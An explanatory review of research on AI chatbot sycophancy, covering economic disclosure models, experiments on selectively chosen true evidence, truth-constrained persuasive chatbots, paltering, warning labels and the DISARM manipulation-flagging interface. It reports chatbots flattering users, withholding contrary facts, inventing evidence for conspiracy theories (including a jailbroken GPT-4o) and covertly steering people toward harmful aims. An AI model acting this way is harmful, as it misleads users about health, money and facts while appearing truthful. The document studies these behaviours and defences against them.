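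Bayes' rule constrains the prosecutor because the judge's belief, averaged over the possible outcomes, must equal the belief she started with. She ends at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in the other 40, which averages to 30%. The limit of 1/99 follows from the same constraint. Whatever investigation the prosecutor designs, the share of innocent defendants he can get convicted is at most the prior odds of guilt divided by the odds at which the judge convicts, which here is 3/7 divided by 1. If the prior odds were even and she convicted only at 99%, he could get at most one innocent defendant in 99 convicted. So a well-informed listener is easy to influence when she is already nearly convinced or when she acts on modest confidence, but it is hard to make her certain of something false.

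The comparison with a chatbot is inexact in two ways. The prosecutor has a fixed aim, unlike the modelled chatbot. He must also report everything his investigation finds, whereas the factual sycophant looks at its facts first and then withholds some.

Cheng and Reshidi also assume that users know the rule by which a company turns its model's assessments into answers, because the company publicly commits to it before any question is asked. Even so, truthful reporting is never the company's best policy, whatever the pattern of checking, because users remain unsure how reliable the model is. Under these assumptions, telling users how answers are produced would not remove the company's reason to distort them.

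### When scepticism forces disclosure

Other economic models deal with withheld evidence directly, and the earliest are optimistic. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller knows how many are inside. He may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since with three apples he would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude there are exactly six. He gains nothing by being vague, so he states the true number.

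*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. Buyers assume that anything he conceals is unfavourable, so his best response is to reveal everything. If this argument were applied to a factual sycophant, the flu-shot user would assume that every fact the chatbot omitted counts against her view. A company that wanted her to believe its chatbot would then have it report both the study and the allergic reaction.

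The argument depends on the seller losing money when buyers are suspicious. The chatbot in the simulations follows a fixed rule and does not become more forthcoming when a user doubts it. A real company might change its product if sceptical users left, but not if they enjoyed having the chatbot agree with them and stayed.

Buyers must also be able to tell that something is missing. Milgrom points out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Someone reading a short chatbot reply is in a similar position, except that Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts exist. Milgrom suggests modelling concealment by making that number random and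 impossible to verify, but does not pursue the idea.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers keep quiet about things such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price without changing what the firm earns. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. Suppose that good news would make a share worth $100 and bad news would make it worthless, that the two are equally likely, and that the manager has the news only half the time. If he stays silent whenever he has bad news or none, investors will value a silent firm's shares at about $33. A manager with bad news therefore gains by saying nothing. If investors knew that he had the news, his silence would bring the price down to zero.

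A chatbot user is in the same position as the investors. When the chatbot mentions only the allergic reaction, she cannot tell whether it left out a reassuring study or found none. Even if she knows that it always takes her side when it can, how much the report should change her belief depends on how many items the chatbot had to choose from. Her belief should rise from 50% to 60% if the report was the only item, to 57% if there were two, and to just 50.1% if there were ten. She cannot learn that number from the reply, even though what it says is true.

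Competition between sources can help a reader who lacks this knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision-maker who hears from several parties that can conceal evidence but not falsify it. Having more parties is generally not enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because each party then has a reason to reveal what others would hide.

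Two sycophantic chatbots do not provide that kind of competition. If the user expresses the same doubt to both, both will look for alarming facts, and she may take their agreement as confirmation. She could create some opposition by telling one chatbot that she doubts the vaccine and the other that she trusts it. With ten facts each, they would almost certainly give her one fact on each side. That would prevent a false conviction, but she would not learn which side has more evidence.

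### What a warning would have to convey

A user who is warned that chatbots "may be sycophantic" learns that selection happens, but the models imply that she also needs to know how much. The table shows how many supportive replies in a row would take her from 50% to 99% confidence in the falsehood if she voiced the falsehood every time. The figures are hand calculations from the settings Chandra and colleagues used, and assume that she holds a fixed belief about π and knows how many facts the chatbot has.

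| What the user believes π to be | Factual chatbot, two facts | Factual chatbot, ten facts | Chatbot that may invent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive user) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 34 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 172 | 219 |

With ten facts, a warning that led the user to expect occasional sycophancy would barely help if the chatbot were always sycophantic. She would reach 99% confidence after 14 supportive replies, two more than without the warning. If she believed π was 0.9, she would need 172 replies, more than the whole simulated conversation contains. With two facts, the number of replies needed varies less, because each reply is still fairly good evidence. In that case, she benefits mainly from giving more weight to disagreement. A fully sycophantic chatbot contradicts her only when both facts do, so a contradiction should shift her odds by a factor of 9/4,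 compared with 3/2 for a naive user.

The size of the bias also matters when the answer is an amount. In the model that Conlon and Schwardmann propose, a chatbot shifts its answer towards the user's leaning by an amount β, and she subtracts the shift she expects, β̂. The gap between two users with opposite leanings then changes by

*w* × [2(β − β̂) − initial gap]

where *w* is the weight they give to the advice. Suppose that one user favours investing 20% of her savings and another 80%, and that both give the advice half the weight. If they expect a shift of ten points and get one, the gap shrinks from 60 points to 30. If the chatbot shifts its answers by 25 points, the gap shrinks only to 45. If it shifts them by 40 and the users expect no shift at all, the gap grows to 70. Sycophancy drives people apart in this model only when the unexpected part of the shift is more than half the initial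 gap. Users who are right about the average shift are not misled on average, even if they can't identify it in a particular reply.

This correction works because the chatbot's answer still contains its own estimate, which the user can approximately recover. She cannot recover an omitted fact in the same way. Suppose she knows the chatbot is always sycophantic but thinks it chooses each reply from two facts when it chooses from ten. With ten facts, the chatbot can almost always find one that supports her view, so she will give every supportive reply too much weight, and 17 in a row will make her 99% sure. Knowing π correctly would do little to protect her from this error.

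A general notice cannot supply the missing information, because the number of facts and the balance between them differ from question to question, but a count attached to each reply could. If the chatbot described the allergic reaction and added that four of the ten items it had found pointed to danger and six to safety, the user's estimate of the danger should fall from 50% to 31%. She would reach the same estimate by reading all ten, assuming as before that the items are independent and equally strong. The count would have to come from a search that ignored her opinion, and someone would have to be able to check it. Such a warning would be an interaction-level safeguard, because it changes how the system collects evidence.

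## Experiments on selected evidence and truthful-only answers

The mathematical models assume a user who updates by Bayes' rule. Experiments can show what real people do when every example they see is true but was chosen to suit them, and how much it helps to instruct a chatbot to give only truthful answers.

### A puzzle in which every example is true

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. People tend to guess something too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two", and then look for more examples that fit. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even.

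Each participant played three rounds with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. In every round they saw a sequence, wrote down their guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the researchers varied how the chatbot picked the other two.

| Instruction to the chatbot | Possible next sequence for someone who guesses "increases by 2" | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
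|---|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed list of random even numbers | Unrelated to the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Contradict the guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Fit the guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| None about which sequences to pick (default) | Left to the model | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth condition, the researchers told the chatbot to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically but gave it no instruction about sequences. In this condition, 11.8% of participants found the rule.

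The instructions in the first three rows required every sequence to follow the true rule, and Batista and Griffiths describe the default chatbot's examples as valid too, so a factual-only rule would have removed nothing. Participants with the default chatbot still found the answer only a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences. Their confidence rose only slightly, so most of the gap in confidence arose because the random sequences made participants doubt their guesses and the default chatbot's sequences did not. That doubt was justified, since nearly everyone's guess was wrong.

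Examples that contradicted the player's guess helped less than random ones. One likely reason is that 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but still fits "even numbers in equal steps", so a player can adjust the guess slightly and still be wrong. A random set of even numbers can rule out several mistaken rules at once. The advantage of contradicting examples over confirming ones, 14.1% against 8.4%, could also be due to chance.

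Of the participants who saw random sequences, 16.1% left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. People who stayed with the harder, random version may have been better at puzzles, but this is unlikely to explain the main result. If everyone who left the random group had failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%. If none of them had changed their confidence, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

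The task is a greater limitation. It took about five minutes, paid $1.10 and concerned a rule that nobody cared about beforehand. Batista and Griffiths note that beliefs about politics or society could be harder to shift, or easier if developers have trained models to avoid giving offence. They also suggest that the default chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request to verify it. In that case, its choice of examples would come from following instructions too readily rather than from a tendency to agree with people's opinions.

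### One-sided facts and flattery

Two experiments on political topics separated what a chatbot says from how pleasantly it says it. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people discuss issues such as gun control with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the team's third experiment, in which 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the agreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others validated the person without giving any.

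The increase in how extreme and certain people's attitudes were came mainly from the one-sided facts, while their enjoyment came mainly from the validation. Participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A developer who removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts would therefore make the chatbot less enjoyable but leave most of its effect on beliefs.

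*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ranked-choice voting, a policy that many Americans know little about. Researchers randomly assigned participants to search results that favoured or opposed it, delivered in a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant strongly affected attitudes, and the tone had a smaller effect. People who already knew about the policy were less affected by both. Because the slant did not depend on participants' views, the experiment measures the effect of one-sided information but not of information matched to the user.

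### Telling a persuasive chatbot to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a truthfulness instruction. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 continued. They exchanged an average of four or five messages with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory, then rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

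The first three studies used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first used a jailbroken version, in which further training had removed almost all of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the second used the standard model. In both, the researchers told the chatbot that it could invent evidence. The third also used the standard model, but the researchers told it that it must always use "accurate and truthful arguments".

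| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it | False claims among those supporting the theory | Conversations in which it argued for the theory as told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 97% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 97% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 818 | +4.55 points | −10.98 points | 5.9% | 85.2% |

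OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, but the accuracy instruction removed about three-fifths of the increase in belief. It had no clear effect on the model's ability to talk people out of a theory. The instruction is attractive as a safeguard because it weakened misleading arguments much more than sound ones.

The reduction had two causes. The accuracy-constrained model did not try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that the model often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in such conversations. In the others, the model argued for the theory, but its effect was only about 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard model's.

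Belief rose by about seven points less than with the standard model. These figures suggest that weaker persuasion accounts for roughly four of those points, and the model's failure to take the assigned side for the other three. By this calculation, that failure contributed slightly less than half of the reduction, although Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to it. The split is approximate because the model probably failed to argue for the theories with the least true evidence, so the conversations where it complied would be the easier cases.

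The third study has two weaknesses. The researchers did not preregister it (file a separate public plan before collecting the data), though they reused the second study's procedure and main analysis. They also recruited its participants separately, and the average age was about 48, compared with 59 in the earlier studies. However, chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result, because arguments against the theories worked about as well in all three studies and age had no reliable connection with how easily people changed their minds.

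### Misleading people with true statements

Costello and colleagues attribute at least part of the remaining increase in belief to paltering, the use of truthful statements to create a false impression. For example, someone might be unsure whether aircraft secretly spray the public with chemicals. A chatbot could truthfully tell her that governments have seeded clouds to make rain and that the US Navy released bacteria over San Francisco in 1950 to study germ warfare. If it did not add that the trails behind aircraft are mostly ice formed from water vapour in the exhaust, she might reasonably become more suspicious. Fact-checking each statement would find no error, because only the conclusion they suggest together is false.

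In the third study, 5.9% of the checkable claims were still false, but with about twelve such claims per conversation, that was fewer than one false claim per conversation on average. To see whether persuasion depended on falsehoods, the researchers looked at the quarter of conversations in each study with the highest average accuracy. In these conversations, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 10.7 points with the jailbroken model, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.12 with the constrained one. The increases in the second and third studies were close to the averages for all conversations in those studies.

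This comparison is less secure than a randomised one because the model was probably more accurate about theories with more true evidence in their favour, which are easier to argue for honestly. Even so, if accurate conversations with the standard model were almost as persuasive as the rest, fewer false claims may not fully explain why the constrained model was less convincing. The accuracy instruction asked for accurate *arguments* and mentioned logical accuracy as a goal, so it may also have discouraged misleading inferences. A rule that only required each statement to be true might achieve less.

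Paltering can also occur when a chatbot mentions all the relevant facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 models 160 scenarios, each with three facts for a decision and three against it. The models wrote one summary with neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as a financial firm that wanted more customers. The models rarely left out a fact because of the goal. Even in the model whose selection changed most, the imbalance between favourable and unfavourable facts grew by only about one fact in every eleven summaries.

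The goal mostly affected order and wording. The models put favourable facts before unfavourable ones more often, by 4 to 17 percentage points depending on the model. All 12 models also used more favourable wording, equivalent to giving a positive slant to 15 to 30 of every 100 neutral mentions. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 could become "just $8,900", which makes the same number sound small. Giannouris and colleagues did not test how readers responded, and their models served an institution's goal, not a user's opinion. But their results suggest that omission depends on whether the model is given a short list of facts. The chatbots that Conlon and Schwardmann studied had no such list and favoured considerations that supported the user.

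Bhattacharjee and colleagues classify omission as a form of sycophancy. A factual-only rule could also miss two other forms in their classification, because a chatbot could use either without saying anything false about vaccines. One is "balanced" framing or leading questions that guide the user towards a preferred conclusion without endorsing it. The other is matching the user's certainty, so that the reply expresses more or less confidence than the evidence warrants.

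Corrections are also harder to write when nothing in the conversation was false. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, after the chatbot had tried to persuade participants of a conspiracy theory, they were all told that it might have used false information. A second chatbot then rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly six points below where it had started. A correction for paltering would have to supply the facts that the first chatbot had left out, because there would be no false claims to rebut.

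### Newer models, and what people would post

In Costello and colleagues' fourth study, each of the 1,272 participants talked to one of four models that were then among the most capable. The models were again allowed to invent evidence. When told to promote the theories, three of them did so and raised belief: Claude Opus 4.6 by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2, given the same instruction, usually argued against the theory and lowered belief by 14.0 points. It tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations.

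Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims in these conversations were false, although the researchers had not told it to be accurate. Developers can therefore build this kind of resistance into a model, though most of the models in the study lacked it. Among the three models that complied, Claude raised belief in the theories the most, even though about 41% of its claims for them were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not show that accuracy makes an argument more persuasive. It does suggest that a model can be highly persuasive without relying mainly on false claims.

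The researchers also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and to say how likely they would be to share it. Conversations against a theory reduced the proportion of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations in favour of a theory increased that proportion by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. With these models, the two kinds of conversation had changed private belief by similar amounts, so the difference must have arisen when people considered speaking publicly.

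People may hesitate because they worry that sharing something false would hurt their reputation. This hesitation could limit how far a distorted belief spreads. It protects the person who holds the belief less, since they could skip a flu shot without posting about it. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers did not want anyone to publish conspiracy theories.

### How much carries over to a sycophantic chatbot

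The chatbots in these studies argued for a fixed side, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would give a user who doubted the conspiracy theory more reasons to doubt it. The experiments therefore show how far a one-sided set of mostly true claims can move an undecided person in about five minutes, but not how often a sycophantic chatbot would present such a set.

Some of the benefit of the accuracy instruction may not carry over. A model can easily recognise an instruction to promote a conspiracy theory as harmful, and GPT-5.2 seems to have been well prepared for it. A user who says she has been wondering about vaccine safety gives the model no such instruction to refuse. In other conversations, however, the model changed sides while presenting accurate facts. The same could happen to a sycophantic chatbot that had to look up evidence before replying, particularly if it found little to support the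 user.

An ordinary chatbot also has fewer falsehoods to remove. Nearly a quarter of the standard model's claims in favor of the theories were false, but it was allowed to make things up. When the same model argued against the theories, only 4.5% of its claims were false. A factual-only rule would help less with a sycophantic chatbot whose statements were already mostly true than it did with the experimental chatbot.

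For these reasons, the overall reduction of three-fifths probably overstates how much the rule would help against sycophancy. The reduction of about a third in conversations where the model still took the assigned side is a better guide, though it too depends on how many falsehoods there were to begin with. The number puzzle shows that the rule may bring no benefit when plenty of true examples fit a mistaken idea. Developers still have good reason to adopt it, since it reduced misleading persuasion and appeared to do little to weaken honest persuasion, but users would have to allow for evidence the model had not shown them.

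How much of the problem remains also depends on what else the chatbot tells people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the advice was informative enough to outweigh its slant on average, though less so when they made the chatbot more sycophantic. In the puzzle, the confirming examples gave participants with a mistaken guess almost no information that could correct it.

### Why people do not allow for missing evidence

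Readers could protect themselves by asking what a one-sided answer leaves out. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people do this under almost ideal conditions. A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. An information source then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding others if needed to show at least three.

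In one round, the first number was 150, so most people guessed "above 100". The source then showed 110, 150 and 110, and withheld 50 and 90. A participant could work out that the two hidden numbers were below 100 and that such numbers average 70. Using 70 for each gives an estimate of 110, which happened to be exactly right. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. People in a comparison group, who saw "70" in place of each hidden number, estimated almost 110 on average. Those who had to remember to account for the hidden numbers estimated 119 on average.

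Across all rounds, participants' estimates were on average about halfway between the correct inference and the one that ignores hidden numbers. But many participants made the full correction, and many others made none. All of them knew how the source chose what to show and had to pass a test on it before starting, so many reasoned like the naive users in the mathematical models even though they met the models' definition of informed users.

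Enke argues that participants often did not think of the hidden numbers. In one treatment the source withheld numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct, yet many participants still averaged only the numbers they could see. More people ignored the hidden numbers when the visible ones were harder to average, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to work out. Chatbot replies may also give readers so much to think about that they overlook what is missing, since the standard model in the conspiracy experiments wrote about 1,250 words per conversation.

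People also make this mistake when another person withholds the information. In an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Grossman and Milgrom showed that, in theory, fully suspicious receivers would force senders to reveal everything. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of the same mistake in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes.

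The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. Jin and colleagues found the lack of suspicion when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Enke gave participants the correct answer after each of several practice rounds and saw no improvement. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied conversations with AI assistants about reasoning questions. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

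Those assistants argued for false answers, which feedback can expose. Selected facts are still true when checked, and on a subject such as vaccine safety a user may never get clear feedback that her conclusion was wrong. A reminder at the moment of judgement does not depend on such feedback. When Enke added a note to the decision screen telling participants to pay attention to the numbers they did not see, neglect fell by about half. These participants already knew how many numbers were hidden and whether they were probably above or below 100, so they could act on the reminder immediately.

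## Experiments on warning labels and disclosures

Enke's one-line reminder helped people who could work out roughly what was hidden. Chatbot users often don't know that anything is missing. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues which found that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy while it is happening. Labels are an easy way to warn them, and legislators have already proposed some. An ideal reasoner, like the informed user that Chandra and colleagues modelled, would apply the warning to every reply, but ordinary people may read it and carry on as before.

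### Three banners above a sycophantic chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute, such as one about excluding someone or interfering in somebody else's business. Each participant discussed their own case over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and to be polite and empathic.

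All participants talked to the same chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner. The basic banner was "This chatbot is AI, not human." The sycophancy banner identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The harm banner repeated the sycophancy banner's text and added a sentence about negative effects on people's relationships and well-being.

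Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how right they thought they had been. They also said whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. Together, these answers measured their intention to repair the relationship. The table compares each group with the group that had no banner. Differences are given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

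| Outcome | Basic banner | Sycophancy banner | Harm banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
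| Intention to repair | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The basic banner had no detectable effect, probably because it told people what they already knew. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues told participants only that they would talk to "an advisor", and 94% of those who talked to a language model identified it as an AI. The language model still persuaded people more often than human advisers did, in 83% of conversations compared with 65%.

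The sycophancy and harm banners slightly lowered trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to return. An effect of −0.18 means that if one person who saw the banner and one who did not were picked at random, the person who saw it would trust the chatbot less about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect. Neither banner changed how understood, validated and cared for participants felt. None of the three banners had a statistically significant effect on participants' belief that they were in the right or on their intention to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, and so may give "a false sense of protection".

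### How much benefit the results leave open

A non-significant result can mean that a label does nothing, or that the experiment was too small to detect its effect. To distinguish these cases, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would interest them. They would count a label as ineffective only if the confidence interval excluded a benefit that large.

Only two of the six intervals, those for the basic and harm banners' effects on intention to repair, clearly rule out a benefit of 0.15. The interval for the basic banner's effect on people's belief that they were in the right ends at that threshold. The other three extend to benefits of 0.17 to 0.20, so they are inconclusive by the researchers' own test. The data support the paper's statement that labels do not *reliably* reduce sycophancy's influence, but not its statement that they do not reduce it. If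 the estimated effect stayed near 0.08, ruling out a benefit of 0.15 would take about 1,600 people per group, and this experiment had about 650.

The contrast between perception and influence is also weaker than it first appears. The harm banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, nearly the same amount, although only the first effect was significant. The contrast is clearer for intention to repair, which the banner left almost unchanged.

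This experiment had no group that talked to a non-sycophantic chatbot, so its results don't show how much of sycophancy's effect the labels removed. A reduction of 0.09 in people's belief that they were right would be a tenth of the effect if sycophancy had raised that belief by 0.9, but half if it had raised it by 0.18. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* did include such a group, whose neutral AI had the same instructions on tone as the sycophantic one but presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Participants in the labeling experiment answered the questions about the dispute only after the conversation, so the experiment did not measure how far anyone's view moved.

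The participants' views also cannot be compared with a correct answer, because the disputes were ambiguous. Some participants may well have been in the right, so a label that made all of them doubt themselves would not necessarily make their beliefs more accurate.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result for political discussion. Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the tendency of sycophantic AI to make people overconfident. Because both the subject and the outcome were different, the weak effect of labels is probably not limited to personal quarrels.

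### Flagging manipulation as it happens

A much more detailed disclosure had a much larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built DISARM, a chat interface that flags a chatbot's manipulative tactics reply by reply and shows the purpose they may serve. They tested it on 488 people in the United States.

Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and how confident they were in each rating. They then chose a topic from those on which they had given the lowest ratings. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had instructions to steer them towards a harmful aim without revealing it. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. Before each reply, it decided whether to use one of 17 manipulative tactics, such as flattery or an appeal to authority.

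Each participant sent seven to ten messages. The chat window looked ordinary to 250 participants, while the other 238 saw a notice interrupt the conversation after the chatbot's third reply. The notice warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Participants could click a tag to see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary that counted the manipulative replies so far and described what a healthier assistant would have done.

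Participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. After adjustment for topic, the difference was about 12 points (confidence interval 8 to 16). Participants who saw the disclosures also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale) and were less inclined to act on it.

The disclosures did not affect confidence, which rose by about 11 points in both groups. Some of this increase could be justified, since participants had just spent time thinking about the question, but the result is consistent with Marvel and Ju's finding. A disclosure may keep someone from adopting a new belief without making her less sure of the one she has.

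### Why DISARM had a larger effect than the banners

The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap in their results to any one of them. DISARM identified what the chatbot was doing in particular sentences. The sycophancy banner stated only that the chatbot "may" agree, although it had been instructed to take the participants' side throughout. However, the comparison group in the DISARM experiment received no warning, so the results do not show that this much detail was necessary. A plain notice after the third reply might have achieved much of the effect.

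Timing may also matter. People easily stop noticing a banner that never changes, and Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to repeated security warnings. When they tried an early version of DISARM on 12 people, participants rarely used a panel that stayed open beside the chat, but they did engage with the tags beneath replies. That version's chatbot was also so obviously manipulative that participants recognised the manipulation unaided and had less reason to look at the disclosures, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. People may also have had less reason to look at the basic banner, since it told them nothing new.

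DISARM also had an easier task, because its chatbot pushed people towards beliefs they had initially rated low. Anyone who completely ignored the chatbot would keep her original beliefs, which counted as full protection in that experiment. Someone in a dispute who ignores a sycophantic chatbot also keeps her original opinion, but distrusting the chatbot gives her no new reason to question it. She may also be less inclined to resist, since many people are glad to hear that they were right, while few want a chatbot to steer them secretly into risky investments.

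Smith and colleagues instructed the chatbot to back off when a participant resisted, which may have increased the notice's effect. Participants who argued after seeing the notice would have faced less pressure from then on. A commercial chatbot might not behave this way. In Anthropic's data on personal guidance, sycophancy was twice as common in conversations where users pushed back.

Finally, DISARM read the chatbot's own plan for each reply instead of detecting manipulation from the text. An ordinary product would lack this information, and a chatbot that became sycophantic through training has no such written plan to read. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics and aims from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An automatic classifier hardly agreed with them at all (0.01 to 0.11).

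Agreement with the user may be easier to detect than a hidden aim, because the user's opinion and the reply are both on the screen. But the interface would also have to assess whether the agreement was warranted. In the flu-shot example, it would have no misleading phrase to highlight, because the report of the allergic reaction was true and the problem was that the chatbot left out the study.

The 78% figure therefore probably overstates what a disclosure about sycophancy could achieve. The researchers chose statements that had produced the largest shifts in an earlier study and gave the chatbot only harmful aims. Participants who had just read that the chatbot was manipulating them may also have been reluctant to report that it had changed their minds. Even when they could see the tags, participants showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in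 fewer than 5%. Those who resisted less tended to shift more, but this may be because people who are hard to persuade object more often.

### What people learn from an assistant's mistakes

Experience with a consistently wrong assistant led participants in a study by Jones and colleagues to rely on it less only when they learned the correct answers. Their instructions mildly warned them that the adviser "may not always be correct" and told them to think critically about its information. Each participant then discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. For some participants, the model argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations.

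Participants had been unsure of their original answer to the fifth question, and the model always disagreed with it. Without feedback, 89% switched to the model's answer when it had been wrong four times, and 90% did when it had been right four times. Every group received the same instructions, so the experiment cannot show how much the warning helped, but the warning was plainly not enough. Even when feedback had exposed four errors, 61% still switched to the model's answer on the fifth question, though the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

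Participants who received no feedback thought the consistently wrong model was wrong more often than the consistently right one, rating them 4.0 and 3.0 on average on a seven-point scale, but they followed both equally often. Participants who saw the sycophancy banner likewise reported less trust without clearly changing their judgements. In the feedback experiment, the model contradicted people on the final question, so a wish to hear that they were right cannot fully explain why lower trust did not change their behaviour.

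People resisted some false arguments when they knew the subject. In a later experiment, participants who received no feedback discussed several questions on which they had been confident. When the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. But rejecting the model's false arguments did not make them less likely to follow it on the final question. They judged each argument separately and did not form a lasting opinion of the model.

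People who learn that an assistant is unreliable may not learn why. After four of the model's errors were exposed, participants thought it about equally likely that it was making honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.7 and 5.9 on seven-point scales). The reason matters because disagreement from a sycophantic assistant deserves extra weight, but a user who has only become more sceptical might dismiss the rare reply that corrects her.

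### When disclosure makes advice worse

Research on human advisers shows that disclosure can do harm. In Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When the experimenters disclosed this conflict of interest, the advisers suggested even higher figures, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found that disclosure can leave people feeling more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

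A banner would not make a chatbot exaggerate, because the text on the screen is not part of the chatbot's instructions. The company might respond more like the human advisers. With a label in place, the company could feel less need to reduce the sycophancy, and could point to the label if a user complained. Users could also discount the chatbot's advice too little, as people did with the human advisers, since this failure depends only on the person receiving the advice.

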